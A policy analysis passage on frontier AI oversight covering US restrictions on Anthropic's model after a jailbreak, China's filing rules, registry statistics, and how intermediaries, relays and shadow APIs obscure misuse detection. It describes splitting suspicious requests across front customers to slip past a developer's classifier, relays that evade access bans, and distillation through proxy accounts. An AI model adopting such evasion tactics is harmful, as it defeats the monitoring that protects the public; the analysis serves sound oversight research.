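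Access controls also work quickly and across every channel. The June letter applied to Anthropic's own app, its API, the cloud platforms and the company's foreign staff. In the same situation, California's law would have required only disclosure, and the Chinese Measures would not have covered private contracts or internal use. The EU can order a model withdrawn from its market, but that wouldn't stop an attacker elsewhere from using the model against a European hospital.

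This is a strong argument for having the power to restrict a model, but it is much less clear that June was the right occasion to use it. Anthropic's tests suggest that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models. The company also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The episode didn't really test selecting users by nationality either, since everyone lost access. Transformer argues that the government wanted this result and used export law to get it.

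### Secret rules, uneven treatment and angry allies

Anthropic received a letter requiring it to withdraw its best models, with no details of the danger. The voluntary framework is just as opaque. The administration reportedly finished it in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, is suing to obtain it.

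*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what remained unclear in October, including which models the framework covers and whether developers that join it may share those models with foreign governments. The European Commission can demand access to a model to test it, so a developer could be required to give the Commission access that it had promised the US government it would withhold.

Keeping the test questions in the government's cyber benchmark secret is justified. If they were published, developers could train their models to score below the threshold, and attackers would learn which abilities worried officials most. These risks don't justify hiding who makes the decision, how long a restriction lasts or how a company can appeal. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, also points out that a developer can find out whether a classified benchmark covers its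 model only by approaching the government, which makes the voluntary scheme hard to avoid.

Critics also suspected that the June directive reflected a grudge against Anthropic. The Defense Department had labelled the company a supply chain risk in February, after a dispute over military uses of Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the directive. Rozenshtein relayed reports that the government had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber abilities.

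The request to OpenAI two weeks later weakens this suspicion, although Anthropic had received an order. Even the Center for American Progress, which calls the new system dangerous, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have taken it. Its main worry is that the criteria are unpublished, so a president could, for example, secretly approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democratic National Committee.

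Supporters of the order can reply that clear criteria need a starting point. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* values the government benchmark because a workable mandatory system would need a way to measure when a model has become dangerous. The government would also need milder remedies. Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) calls for a standard evaluation process and a proportionate response. In Fable 5's case, an order to block the reported technique by a set date might have been enough, since the dispute ended in roughly that way.

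The weak legal basis has mattered surprisingly little. Anthropic disagreed with the directive but complied the same evening, and OpenAI agreed to a limited launch without any order. A developer that depends on the government for contracts and permits has good reasons not to sue, so a legally doubtful power can remain effective for a long time. Congress could remove the doubt by creating an express power with published standards and judicial review. Anthropic supports a statutory power to block unsafe models, and the bills described in the previous section would create versions of it.

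CEPA, a think tank focused on US-European relations, argues that the shutdown hurt cyber defenders and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. A European security team that was using Fable 5 to find weaknesses in its own network lost access to the model without warning. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* adds that strict controls encourage buyers to look for other suppliers, even inferior ones, and other countries to develop alternatives.

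Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, rejects the idea that Washington deliberately used a "kill switch" against Europe. He is probably right, since American customers lost the models too. But a company in Lyon choosing a supplier will care about the risk of another shutdown whatever the motive. The US government could reduce that risk by naming trusted partners in allied countries in advance, which the executive order doesn't forbid.

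Open weights limit this design more severely, because export rules exempt published software and a developer can't withdraw files that people have already downloaded. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious candidate for large models, but much less so for a model that runs on two desktop computers.

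## Does a public-service rule move capability into business channels?

Financial regulators have long dealt with the kind of diversion that critics expect from China's AI rules. In *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (2008), the economist Charles Goodhart explains that a rule that really constrains the firms it covers puts them at a disadvantage against firms just outside it, so business moves to those firms. If AI works the same way, a rule on public services will push developers towards selling to businesses.

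### The boundary problem in finance

An appendix to *The fundamental principles of financial regulation* argues that effective regulation usually lowers the return a regulated firm can earn. Customers and investors then find better terms elsewhere, and the regulated firms open connected businesses outside the rules to keep their share. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, banks set up separate investment vehicles outside the regulatory boundary. In the downturn, much of the risk came back to the banks.

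Britain had gone through something similar in the 1970s. Property lending had moved to "fringe banks" outside the main controls, which failed when the property market collapsed in autumn 1973. The Bank of England organised a rescue for the better ones, and a 1979 law extended regulation to all banks.

The appendix doesn't treat every such movement as a failure. When foreign banks financed Canary Wharf, a huge London office project, British regulators were relieved, because they wanted to protect British banks and didn't mind who else lent the money. It can even be a bad sign if nobody tries to avoid a rule, since that may mean the rule constrains nobody.

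The amount of business that moves depends on how easily customers can replace a regulated product with an unregulated one. The appendix therefore recommends drawing the regulatory line between products that customers cannot easily substitute for each other. By that standard, the line between a public chatbot and a private API contract is badly placed, because the developer sells the same model through both.

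A bank that moves a loan to an outside vehicle no longer has it on its own books, but an AI developer can sell the same model to the public and to businesses at the same time. A rule on public services might therefore change which customers get a model first without changing who eventually gets it.

### What the theory predicts for China

A Chinese developer with a new model can probably sell it to a bank for staff use straight away, but has to wait for a filing before it opens a public chatbot. It loses potential public users each month it waits, while it could already be earning money from the bank.

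If the public-service rule moves capability into business channels, we would expect Chinese developers to launch business products before they have approval for public ones, and to release public products later than the technology would allow. We would also expect the gap between business and public launches to shrink as approval gets faster.

A rule would shift developers towards business permanently only if it imposed a lasting burden. The Measures do, because a company remains responsible for what its chatbot tells the public long after it completes the filing. A developer that fears this responsibility may prefer business contracts even if approval takes only a day.

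Lawyers noticed the incentive early. Clifford Chance's *China moves to further regulate artificial intelligence* (2023) advised in May that supplying a product to a selected number of companies, or to a few trial users chosen in advance, should not necessarily trigger the draft rules. The final text made the exemption explicit two months later.

### The summer of 2023

The launches of that year are the best available test, because the rule was new and no Chinese company yet had approval under it.

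| Date in 2023 | Event | Who could use the model |
|---|---|---|
| March 16 | Baidu starts testing Ernie Bot | Invited users |
| April 11 | The CAC publishes its draft | |
| July 7 | Huawei presents Pangu 3.0 | Businesses and scientific institutions |
| July 13 | The CAC publishes the final Measures; JD.com launches ChatRhino | Businesses |
| August 15 | The Measures take effect | |
| August 31 | Baidu opens Ernie Bot after approval | The public |
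| September 7 | Tencent opens Hunyuan | Businesses in China |

Ye (2023), in *China's slow AI roll-out points to its tech sector's new regulatory reality*, counted close to 80 Chinese AI models on July 12 but no chatbot open to the general public. More than 150,000 companies had applied to test Ernie Bot, and over 300 were testing it in areas such as office work, customer service and marketing. Two days later, Fortune's *China AI regulations offer blueprint* (2023) relayed a similar account, in which Chinese chatbots and image generators were either still in development or on trial with business customers.

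Huawei designed Pangu 3.0 for government, finance, mining, railways and weather forecasting, and individuals couldn't use it. According to TechNode's *Huawei unveils updated AI large model* (2023), the head of Huawei's cloud business said the model was not for "writing poems". JD.com, an online retailer, launched ChatRhino for businesses on the day the CAC published the Measures, according to Reuters' *China publishes interim rules on generative AI*.

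The first public approvals came at the end of August. BNN Bloomberg (2023) named Baidu and SenseTime among the first companies to win approval, and the startups Baichuan, Zhipu and MiniMax confirmed that they had also been approved.

The evidence for delay is strong. KrASIA's *Baidu's Ernie Bot among eight Chinese LLM products approved for public launch* (2023) reports that Ernie Bot's invitation-only tests began on March 16, so the public waited 168 days to use it. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said in May that the company was waiting for government approval. Google and Microsoft had taken their chatbots straight to market.

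But only 16 of those 168 days fell after the Measures took effect. For most of that time, Baidu was waiting for the final rules. An analyst at the bank Nomura told Ye that many companies couldn't test their products on a large scale because China had no formal framework yet. Any rule can cause this kind of delay if a government announces it and then takes months to settle it, whatever the rule covers. The episode is therefore weaker evidence of a settled rule's effect than it first appears.

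The evidence that the rule sent developers to business customers is weaker still. JD.com launched ChatRhino on the day the text was published, so it can't have built it in response to that text, although it could have had the April draft in mind. Huawei's choice of railways and mines also fitted what the government wanted. Ye's analysts described industrial use as a goal of the new framework, and MERICS's *China's censors back down on generative AI* argues that the drafters exempted such applications because they mattered for the "real economy".

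If MERICS is right, some of the movement towards business was intended. The CAC had reason to welcome a model that inspects freight wagons, much as British regulators had reason to welcome foreign lenders at Canary Wharf. In both cases, the activity had moved away from the risk the regulators were trying to control. This shift should not reassure a regulator worried about models helping with cyberattacks, because a model sold privately keeps that ability.

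Developers may not have felt much pressure either. The China Project's *This is the state of generative AI in China* described companies that were steadily moving ahead with models as a service for particular industries and showed little concern about domestic regulation. This account is consistent with the delay in public chatbots, since a company can be relaxed about a rule if it had planned to sell to industry anyway.

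Tencent is the clearest case in favour of diversion. By September 7, the Measures were in force and several competitors had approval, but Tencent's public chatbot was still on hold. Cao (2023), in *Tencent unveils Hunyuan foundation AI model for enterprises*, reported that Tencent opened the underlying model to businesses anyway. Businesses therefore got access before the public, as diversion predicts. But Tencent could still release the chatbot later, and it invited its business customers to build apps on Hunyuan. If one of them offered such an app to the public, the model would come back under the Measures.

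### After the first approvals

Qian's *China's AI Landscape*, a study of more than 6,000 entries in China's algorithm and AI registries up to November 2025, found that approval for a new service typically took two to five months. The slower approvals took about as long as Baidu's did in 2023, so the theory would still predict that some newcomers will launch for businesses first.

Established developers have an easier time. Qian found that the registry tracks families of models and generally doesn't show updates. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for example, appear as a single DeepSeek entry, although R1 caused a rush of new applications across the industry. If a company can put each new version into an already filed chatbot, the rule hardly delays its later models. Whether the law allows this is less clear. *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* (Sabio, 2026) advises app makers to check that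 the filing covers the exact version they buy and remains current after updates.

In light of the financial theory, little avoidance among the large Chinese developers could just mean that they have little to avoid after the first filing.

The accounts of Z.ai, formerly known in English as Zhipu, show how business sales grew. In 2025, installations on customers' own premises brought in 534 million yuan, or 73.7 percent of its revenue, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026). Cloud services made up the rest. A private installation for a company's own staff is about as far outside the Measures as a sale in China can be, so these figures look like good evidence that the Measures moved capability into business channels.

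Then the pattern reversed within six months. Zhipu's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports revenue of 954 million yuan, five times as much as a year earlier. Li (2026), in *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%*, breaks it down:

| Z.ai revenue | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open platform and API | 29 million yuan | 825 million yuan |
| General-purpose models installed on premises | 148 million yuan | 67 million yuan |
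| AI agents for businesses | 14 million yuan | 56 million yuan |
| Open platform and API as share of total | 15.2% | 86.5% |

An API open to anyone who pays is more likely to count as a service to the public than an installation inside a bank. So Z.ai's sales moved away from the most clearly exempt channel while the rule stayed the same. This doesn't prove that the money went to regulated services, since a software firm whose engineers call the API for their own work is still exempt. But the shift is hard to explain as an effect of the Measures. Z.ai was also among the first companies with public approval, so its wait for a first filing had ended years earlier.

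### Margins, chips and demand

Margins partly explain why Z.ai earlier preferred private installations. Its API business had a gross margin of minus 0.4 percent in the first half of 2025, so the service cost slightly more to supply than customers paid. A year later the margin was 24.6 percent, a gross profit of about 203 million yuan on sales of 825 million. Total gross profit was 252 million, so the other 129 million of revenue produced about 49 million, a margin of roughly 38 percent.

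Everything else Z.ai sold was therefore still more profitable per yuan of revenue than the API. A company that looked only at margins would have stayed with installations, so demand must explain much of the shift to the API. Token use on Z.ai's platform rose more than 40-fold between the start of 2026 and the results announcement at the end of August, even though the average API price roughly doubled. The company also says its cost of generating each token fell by about 80 percent.

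A developer short of chips would probably look for paying businesses first in any country, even without AI regulation. A free chatbot uses chips constantly and may bring in little money, whereas a company that buys a private installation often supplies its own hardware. American export controls have added to this pressure on Chinese firms. The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026) reports that Z.ai tested one of its newest models entirely on Chinese-made chips as it moved away from imports.

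Competition can also move capability into business channels. Qian reports that the startup 01.AI began with consumer products and turned to business services in early 2025, mainly using DeepSeek's models to build tools for its customers. The change came around the time DeepSeek released R1, a strong rival to any small company's own model, and well over a year after the Measures took effect.

Capability still reached the public directly as well. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) reports that the leading models from Beijing had 1.439 billion registered users by January 2026. That is more than the population of China, which means many people must have more than one account. The city's main AI companies had also served over 30,000 institutions. Two and a half years earlier, Ye had found no chatbot open to the public.

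### Chinese models on a foreign aggregator

The Measures also exempt services for users abroad, so providers could divert capability into foreign API sales too. In early August 2026, Chinese models held the top five places by API calls on OpenRouter, an American aggregator, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese AI Models Sweep Top Five in Global API Calls* (2026). Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 came first, and DeepSeek had two models in the top five.

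The ranking shows that a good deal of Chinese capability reaches users through a channel the Measures don't cover, but it provides very little evidence of why. Xiaomi, DeepSeek and Tencent are also in the Chinese registry, so they didn't go abroad to avoid it. Calls to Tencent's Hy3 rose by more than 999 percent after Tencent open-sourced the model, which suggests that price and availability were the reasons. An American hosting company can run an open-source model without Tencent deciding to favour foreign customers.

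OpenRouter's customers are also unusual in that most want to switch between models easily, and many choose cheap ones. Ranking first on its list doesn't mean ranking first in the global API market, much of which consists of direct contracts that bypass aggregators.

### What the registry can and cannot count

China's registry seems to be a more systematic source. Companies file services based on their own models, but register apps locally if they call a model that has already been filed. If the rule diverts capability into business channels, the balance between filings and registrations might change.

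The figures come from regulators' announcements. MLex reported the figures for June 2025 and, in *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), those for the end of 2025. The totals for June 2026 come from Sabio, those for August 2026 from Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and those for October 2026 from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

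| End of | Filed services | Registered apps | Registered apps as share of all entries | Registered apps as share of entries added since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 439 | 233 | 35% | |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 | 37% | 40% |
| June 2026 | 988 | 598 | 38% | 40% |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 | 40% | 52% |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | 43% | 63% |

The share of registered apps barely moved for a year, though it dipped to 33 percent on November 1, 2025, according to GMT8 Press. This stability doesn't necessarily mean that firms weren't changing channels.

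That conclusion doesn't follow, because both tracks are for services to the public. A developer that gives up its chatbot and sells only to banks for internal use adds nothing to either count. Suppose that in June 2026 another 1,000 companies were using models purely internally. The registered share would still be 598 out of 1,586, or 38 percent, and the registry would contain 61 percent of all these uses. If the number of internal users rose to 10,000, the registered share would stay at 38 percent, but the registry would contain 14 percent of all uses.

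Qian notes that the registry leaves out internal deployments and services built for a single client, so business use must be more common than the entries suggest, probably by a wide margin. Sabio says closed services for business customers are assessed case by case. Even so, many business products appear in the registry. Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and Tencent each have at least one filing for enterprise or productivity tools, and Qian finds a fairly even split between business and consumer products at almost all the leading developers.

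The jump in app registrations after June 2026 needs a different explanation, and enforcement is one likely cause. Local offices registered 224 apps in September and October, almost five times the 46 reported for January and February in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). The national campaign against missing filings had begun in April, and from June the CAC also took public complaints through a special reporting area, according to GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China has opened a "Special Reporting Area"* (2026). Some of the newly registered apps may therefore have already been running for months.

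Firms may also be choosing the lighter procedure. Sabio explains that an app maker that fine-tunes a model usually needs a full filing, while one that calls a filed model unchanged can register instead. A company that wants to launch quickly therefore has a reason to leave the model unchanged and work on its prompts and interface. This would also be a boundary effect, but among services the rule covers, and it would make app makers more dependent on the large developers.

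The recent registrations include an insurer's assistant, a hospital's health adviser and a customer-service agent for the ride-hailing company Didi. In each case, an established organisation is offering AI to the public using another firm's model. If anything, these examples show capability moving from business channels into public services.

A better test of diversion would measure the days between each new model version's first sale to a business and its first public release, then compare developers that already have a filing with those that don't. The registry lacks the data for this test because it doesn't record private sales or most new versions.

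### Paying businesses to choose filed models

The theory assumes that regulated firms earn less than unregulated ones. In parts of China, local governments have reversed that disadvantage by rewarding companies for filing.

The Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area's *2026年上半年人工智能“模型券”办事指南* (2026) is a guide to "model vouchers", which refund organisations in this industrial zone up to half of their spending on AI models, with a maximum refund of 5 million yuan a year. The scheme covers API calls, cloud deployment, private installation and the software part of machines sold with a model preinstalled. The model must have a CAC filing, and the buyer must submit proof.

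If a bank in the zone wants a private installation for its own staff, the Measures probably require no filing for the sale. But if a supplier with a filed model charges 8 million yuan, the bank can get 4 million back, so a supplier with an unfiled model would have to charge 4 million to match. If the filed model's price is 12 million, the refund is capped at 5 million, and the unfiled competitor would have to charge 7 million.

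So a developer that wants to sell only to businesses may still want to file, because its customers lose money if it doesn't. Two Han Kun lawyers predicted in 2023 that filing would become a condition of sale in some industries, and they seem to have been right, at least in this zone. A filed model also has practical advantages for cautious buyers, who can look it up on the CAC's website and later use it in a public app by the lighter route.

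The voucher rules also forbid buyers from renting out or reselling the service and exclude purchases from affiliated companies. Buyers of API or cloud access must submit bills and detailed usage figures, while buyers of private installations must show when and where the supplier delivered the model. A local subsidy office may therefore know more about a private installation than the national AI regulator does. The resale ban also removes one way subsidised access could reach unknown users, though it binds only organisations that apply for the subsidy.

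The scheme is small. The zone set aside 100 million yuan a year, enough for 20 organisations at the maximum rate, and buyers can decline the subsidy. But other places pay developers directly. Qian reports that Xuhui, a district of Shanghai, raised its reward for filing a model from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025, and that dozens of cities offer between 500,000 and 5 million yuan per filing.

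These rewards are large enough to give a startup a reason to enter the regulated sector. *The fundamental principles of financial regulation* notes that regulation sometimes raises profits by increasing customers' confidence or keeping competitors out. The rewards also make the registry even harder to interpret, because some of its growth reflects local governments competing for entries.

The vouchers extend the existing filing review to private sales. That review mostly covers content and data, and it does not test for dangerous capabilities. If several versions of a model share one entry, a bank may also get its refund for a much more capable version than the one the CAC examined.

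### The European comparison

In the EU, a sale to a single bank already triggers the model duties, so a developer can't delay them by starting with business customers. If developers there still sell to businesses first, the model rules can't be the reason.

Commercial motives alone can lead AI developers to sell mostly to businesses. OpenAI faces no registration rule at home, yet its president, Greg Brockman, said in November 2026 that most of its revenue now comes from sales to businesses. Chinese developers' large business sales are therefore weak evidence that the rule diverted capability into business channels. China stood out in the summer of 2023 because it had no public chatbot. I think the rule and the wait for its final text explain most of that absence, but much less of what Chinese developers have sold since.

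The same theory predicts where firms will try to stay outside the boundaries of European law. According to *The fundamental principles of financial regulation*, rules that start at a certain size lead to a cluster of activity just below it. Signs of avoidance in Europe would include models trained with slightly less than 10²⁵ operations, firms that keep their fine-tuning under a third of the original computation, and models that developers release late in Europe or not at all.

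A developer can avoid the European rule only by giving up all its European customers, but it may be able to avoid the Chinese rule just by signing a private contract with a customer who would have bought the model anyway. Under the theory, a line should be drawn where substitution is low, so the EU has chosen the better place for a rule about what models can do. However, there is little evidence on how developers have responded. Launch dates by channel and country would help show whether they are holding models back.

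## What developers and regulators can see through an intermediary

Even if China's rule has diverted little capability into business channels, frontier models now reach a very large number of people through intermediaries. How much this matters for dangerous uses depends on whether anyone can still detect those uses. An investigator normally needs both the text of the requests, which the firm running the model usually has, and the identity of whoever is paying, which the firm dealing with the customer knows.

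### Who holds the records

The current terms of developers, cloud platforms and aggregators divide this information in quite different ways:

| Channel | Who stores the requests | Who can look for misuse | Who can cut off a single user | What the developer learns about the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API, standard terms | OpenAI, for up to 30 days | OpenAI and the app maker | App maker | Which firm holds the account |
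| OpenAI's API, zero retention | Nobody, unless the app maker does | Mainly the app maker | App maker | Which firm holds the account |
| Claude Fable 5 on Amazon Bedrock | AWS, for up to 30 days | AWS and its customer | AWS's customer | Nothing from the stored traffic |
| Claude Fable 5 on Google Cloud | Google, for up to 30 days, with sharing to Anthropic | Google, Anthropic and the customer | Google's customer | Whatever the shared requests reveal |
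| OpenRouter | The hosting company, under its own policy; OpenRouter only by opt-in or in abuse cases | The hosting company and OpenRouter | OpenRouter, for its own account holders | That the request came through OpenRouter |
| Duck.ai | Nobody by default, though Anthropic may keep chats to combat malicious use | Mainly the developer, as requests arrive | DuckDuckGo | That the request came from DuckDuckGo |

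The company that can read a suspicious request often can't block the person who sent it. OpenAI, for example, can suspend an app maker's whole account, but only the app maker can remove one of its users. A cloud platform can add another step, as when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June and had to ask AWS to cut off the people using the model on Bedrock.

When a contract provides for no data retention, the developer can still run an automatic check on each request while the model is answering it. But the developer can't compare a request with earlier ones, because it hasn't kept them.

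A regulator starts with none of these records and has to know which company to ask. In August the EU's AI Office asked developers how they monitor the use of their models. Anthropic could answer for its own API, but AWS holds the stored Bedrock traffic for Fable 5. The Office would have to approach AWS separately, and EU law places few clear duties on a firm that only passes on access to another company's model.

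### Three requests from three customers

Suppose an app maker sells an engineering assistant to 300 small companies and runs it on one developer's API. Together, the companies send 200,000 requests a day. Three of the companies are fronts for a group that wants to disrupt a town's water supply, but each asks something an honest engineer might ask. The first asks how a certain pump controller handles logins, the second asks for help with a faulty script, and the third asks how operators notice that a pump has stopped.

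Suppose also that the developer's classifier flags all three requests, but wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand as well:

200,000 × 0.001 = 200 false flags a day

All the flags arrive under the app maker's name, so a reviewer at the developer sees 203 of them from one account and has little reason to connect these three.

The app maker could attach a code to each customer's requests, which would let the developer sort the flags by customer. If the customers are equally active, each one collects about 0.67 false flags a day, and the chance that a given customer has at least one is

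1 − e^(−0.67) ≈ 0.49

Nearly half of the honest customers therefore have a flag on any given day, and the three fronts, with one each, look just like them. The codes would help much more against a single customer that sent many such requests, because chance alone would produce a customer with five or more flags in one day only about once every five days.

Someone can connect the three fronts only by noticing that the requests concern the same pumps or that the customers are related. The developer can notice the shared pumps if it has kept the text of the requests. The app maker is better placed to notice related customers because it has the payment details, which may show that one card pays for all three accounts. Neither company is likely to be sure without the other's information.

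The channel determines how hard this is. With zero retention, the developer has no text to compare. On Bedrock, AWS would have to make the comparison. If the app maker splits its traffic between two clouds, each may hold only one or two of the three requests.

Without the codes, the developer also can't respond as precisely. It can ask the app maker to investigate, or it can suspend the account and cut off 297 honest companies.

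### The market in unauthorised access

The app maker in this example would probably help if the developer asked. An unauthorised reseller has no interest in helping, because it makes money by selling access to people the developer has excluded.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic supports users in mainland China, and South China Morning Post's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026) describes a grey market that serves them. Resellers run servers known as relays or "transfer stations", which pass customers' requests to the developer under other accounts. The developer sees only the relay, so it can't tell who or where the users are.

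The largest count comes from the security company Team Cymru, which confirmed 10,867 relays over eight days of scanning and later found more than 80,000, according to *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026). These are counts of servers, and one business can run several, so the number of businesses may be much smaller. In one cluster in the United States, more than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to 304 relays, or about 13 addresses per relay. An address can belong to one person or a whole office.

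The trade is hardly secret. An occupant of an ordinary office building in Beijing told The Information that six of the building's roughly 30 tenants sell access to American models (*How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*). *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) reports that such resellers advertise openly and take payment in yuan.

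Lawful aggregators also stand between the developer and the user, so a regulator needs a way to distinguish them from shadow APIs. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides a workable test. It defines a "shadow API" as a service that sells indirect access to closed models on its own credentials, gets around the developer's regional limits, and doesn't document where it sends requests. OpenRouter doesn't meet this definition because it discloses its routing.

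### Two bans and a price

American companies' own access bans would create demand for relays even if China had no filing rule, so the relays don't prove that the rule drives users to intermediaries. A relay that anyone in mainland China can use probably counts as a service to the public under the Chinese Measures, so it would need approval even if OpenAI and Anthropic accepted Chinese customers. A relay for Claude can't use the lighter registration procedure, though a relay for a filed Chinese model perhaps could.

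Both bans would have to end before a Chinese developer could buy Claude directly from Anthropic. Even then, some relays would survive because of their prices and convenience. China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main intelligence agency, published a notice about relays on June 8, 2026, which the state broadcaster carried in 央视新闻's *警惕"AI中转站"数据安全风险 防范要点请牢记* (2026). The notice lists a way around access restrictions as one attraction for users, along with three that don't depend on a ban: one connection to many Chinese and foreign models, prices that can be below the official ones, and familiar payment methods.

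### China's action against relays

The ministry's notice is fairly mild. The ministry accepts that relays fill a gap in the market and advises people to choose authorised ones. It warns of leaked data, weak models sold as strong ones, malicious code, and data sent abroad without the required security assessment. It doesn't mention the risk that someone might use a relay to get help with a weapon. MLex's *China turns AI scrutiny to gateways connecting users to models* (2026) took the notice as a sign that Beijing was extending its scrutiny from developers to intermediaries.

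China's CAC had previously punished several website operators for offering unauthorised access to ChatGPT, according to Tech Edition's *China cracks down on unauthorised ChatGPT access on the mainland*.

China Newsweek's *这门"躺赚"的生意，要凉了？* (2026) describes a relay operator in Shanghai who announced in May that he was closing his service after 37 days in detention. He wrote that the police had held him for obtaining model access illegally and that he expected to be convicted. He didn't mention being accused of running a public service without a filing, so the case is weak evidence that the CAC's filing rule is applied to relays in practice.

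Other operators reacted quickly. One told China Newsweek that his supplier would now accept only resellers with an internet information service licence, which requires a properly established company and, for a business within one province, at least 1 million yuan of registered capital. This is a customer check of a sort, adopted because people in the trade feared arrest. It lets the supplier confirm that a reseller is a real company but gives it no information about the reseller's users.

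By August, police and internet regulators had shut a number of relays and detained operators, according to 钛媒体's *AI中转站的生死一梦*, a contributor's column on a Chinese technology site. Xinhua's official account, *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), reports that by September 2 the CAC's national campaign had removed more than 5.61 million items of content and acted against over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. It lists false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation, and harm to minors as targets but doesn't mention relays, so the totals may or may not include relay operators.

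The column also includes a rough estimate from people in the business that 60 to 70 percent of the relays that could be found by searching disappeared within three months of May. This is hard to reconcile with Team Cymru's figure of 80,000, although that figure comes from scanning for servers, while a search finds shopfronts. The column also describes small relays that close after one to three months and return under a new name, so the crackdown may have hidden much of the trade without ending it.

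### What the buyer actually gets

The number of relays doesn't show how much frontier capability passes through them, because some sell a different model from the one they advertise. Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at the German security research centre CISPA, tested relays for this substitution.

The researchers began with 2,113 papers with published code from two leading AI conferences in 2024. Of these, 92 used language models through an API, and 21 of the 92 used at least one shadow API. By searching public code for those APIs' addresses, the researchers found 17 services that appeared in 187 papers. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and four had closed by the time of writing.

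The researchers then chose three popular services and tested eight models on each against the developers' official versions, averaging three trials. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82 percent through the official API and about 37 percent through the shadow APIs.

A low score could have several causes, such as an unstable connection, so Zhang and colleagues also checked each model's "fingerprint" by comparing its answers to specially designed questions with those of known models. Of the 24 combinations of service and model, 11 failed this test and three more differed substantially from the official version. The method yields probabilities and can't prove which model was running. The researchers don't extend the result to the 14 services they didn't test in depth, and the market is so unstable that it may look different a year later.

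Substitution on this scale would mean that relay traffic overstates the spread of frontier capability, since many customers aren't getting the model they pay for. It can still add risk, because a user who gets another model also gets that model's safeguards, which may be weaker. The harmfulness scores measured in the audit ranged from about 0.23 points below the official model's to nearly twice its value. The models that passed the fingerprint test were probably genuine, so some frontier capability still reaches users through relays.

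Relays may also harm their customers. A doctoral student at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told China Newsweek that her research group tested more than 400 relays and found nine that injected malicious code. That is about 2 percent, but a single such relay could compromise a software firm that lets an AI agent run code on its machines.

### Copying a model through its answers

American officials worry less about individual relay users than about laboratories that use relays for distillation. Anthropic complained in February 2026 of copying through proxy accounts, and the White House made a similar statement in April. The most detailed accusation came in September in a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and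 Z.ai, and alleges that they extracted billions of tokens from American models over millions of requests, starting by late 2024.

According to the advisory, the companies used every kind of channel: developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, relays, and aggregators that automatically hide information about the user. They spread the work so that no single firm would see all of it. This is the water-pump problem on a much larger scale, but copying is easier for a developer to notice because it takes so many requests that even a fraction of the traffic may look odd. Someone planning an attack may need only a few answers, which monitoring for unusual volume will miss.

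The advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until the end of September 2025. The error doesn't refute the main accusation, but it suggests that the agencies compiled the list carelessly.

Independent evidence is less conclusive. Team Cymru found 17 relays that sent traffic directly to Anthropic's API, uploading about 81 gigabytes and downloading 1.4. Markovic reports that this could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, but the researchers couldn't read the requests, so they couldn't confirm copying. Ordinary programming could produce the same pattern, since coding tools often send long files to the model and get a few changed lines back. Someone copying the model would mainly want its answers, so one might expect them to download more.

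Some critics see nothing wrong with the practice. In *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, Klaassen (2026) objects that the US government defends American labs' training on the world's writing as fair use but calls Chinese training on American outputs an attack. This is a good point about fairness, but it doesn't settle the safety question of whether copying moves a dangerous capability to a place where nobody monitors it.

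The agencies allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of Claude Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. Anthropic monitors Fable 5 and can close accounts, but Moonshot released K3 as an open model that anyone can download. If the allegation is right, some of Fable 5's abilities became available outside that monitored service within about two months of Fable 5's launch. It is unclear how much of its ability K3 acquired, since a student model may learn its teacher's way of writing code without learning everything the teacher can do in a cyberattack.

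NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to detect suspicious accounts and to compare activity with cloud platforms and aggregators. They also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. Altering answers is risky when an intermediary pools its users, because a hospital using the same app could also receive the altered answers and have no way of knowing. It would also make audits like CISPA's harder to interpret, because an honest relay could fail a test if the developer had deliberately worsened the answers it passed on.

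### Who should check the customer

No company in the chain sees everything, so a legislator has to decide which one should do the checking and what information it should pass on.

| Who checks | What it is well placed to find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Dangerous requests on its servers; unacceptable contract partners | The people behind apps and relays |
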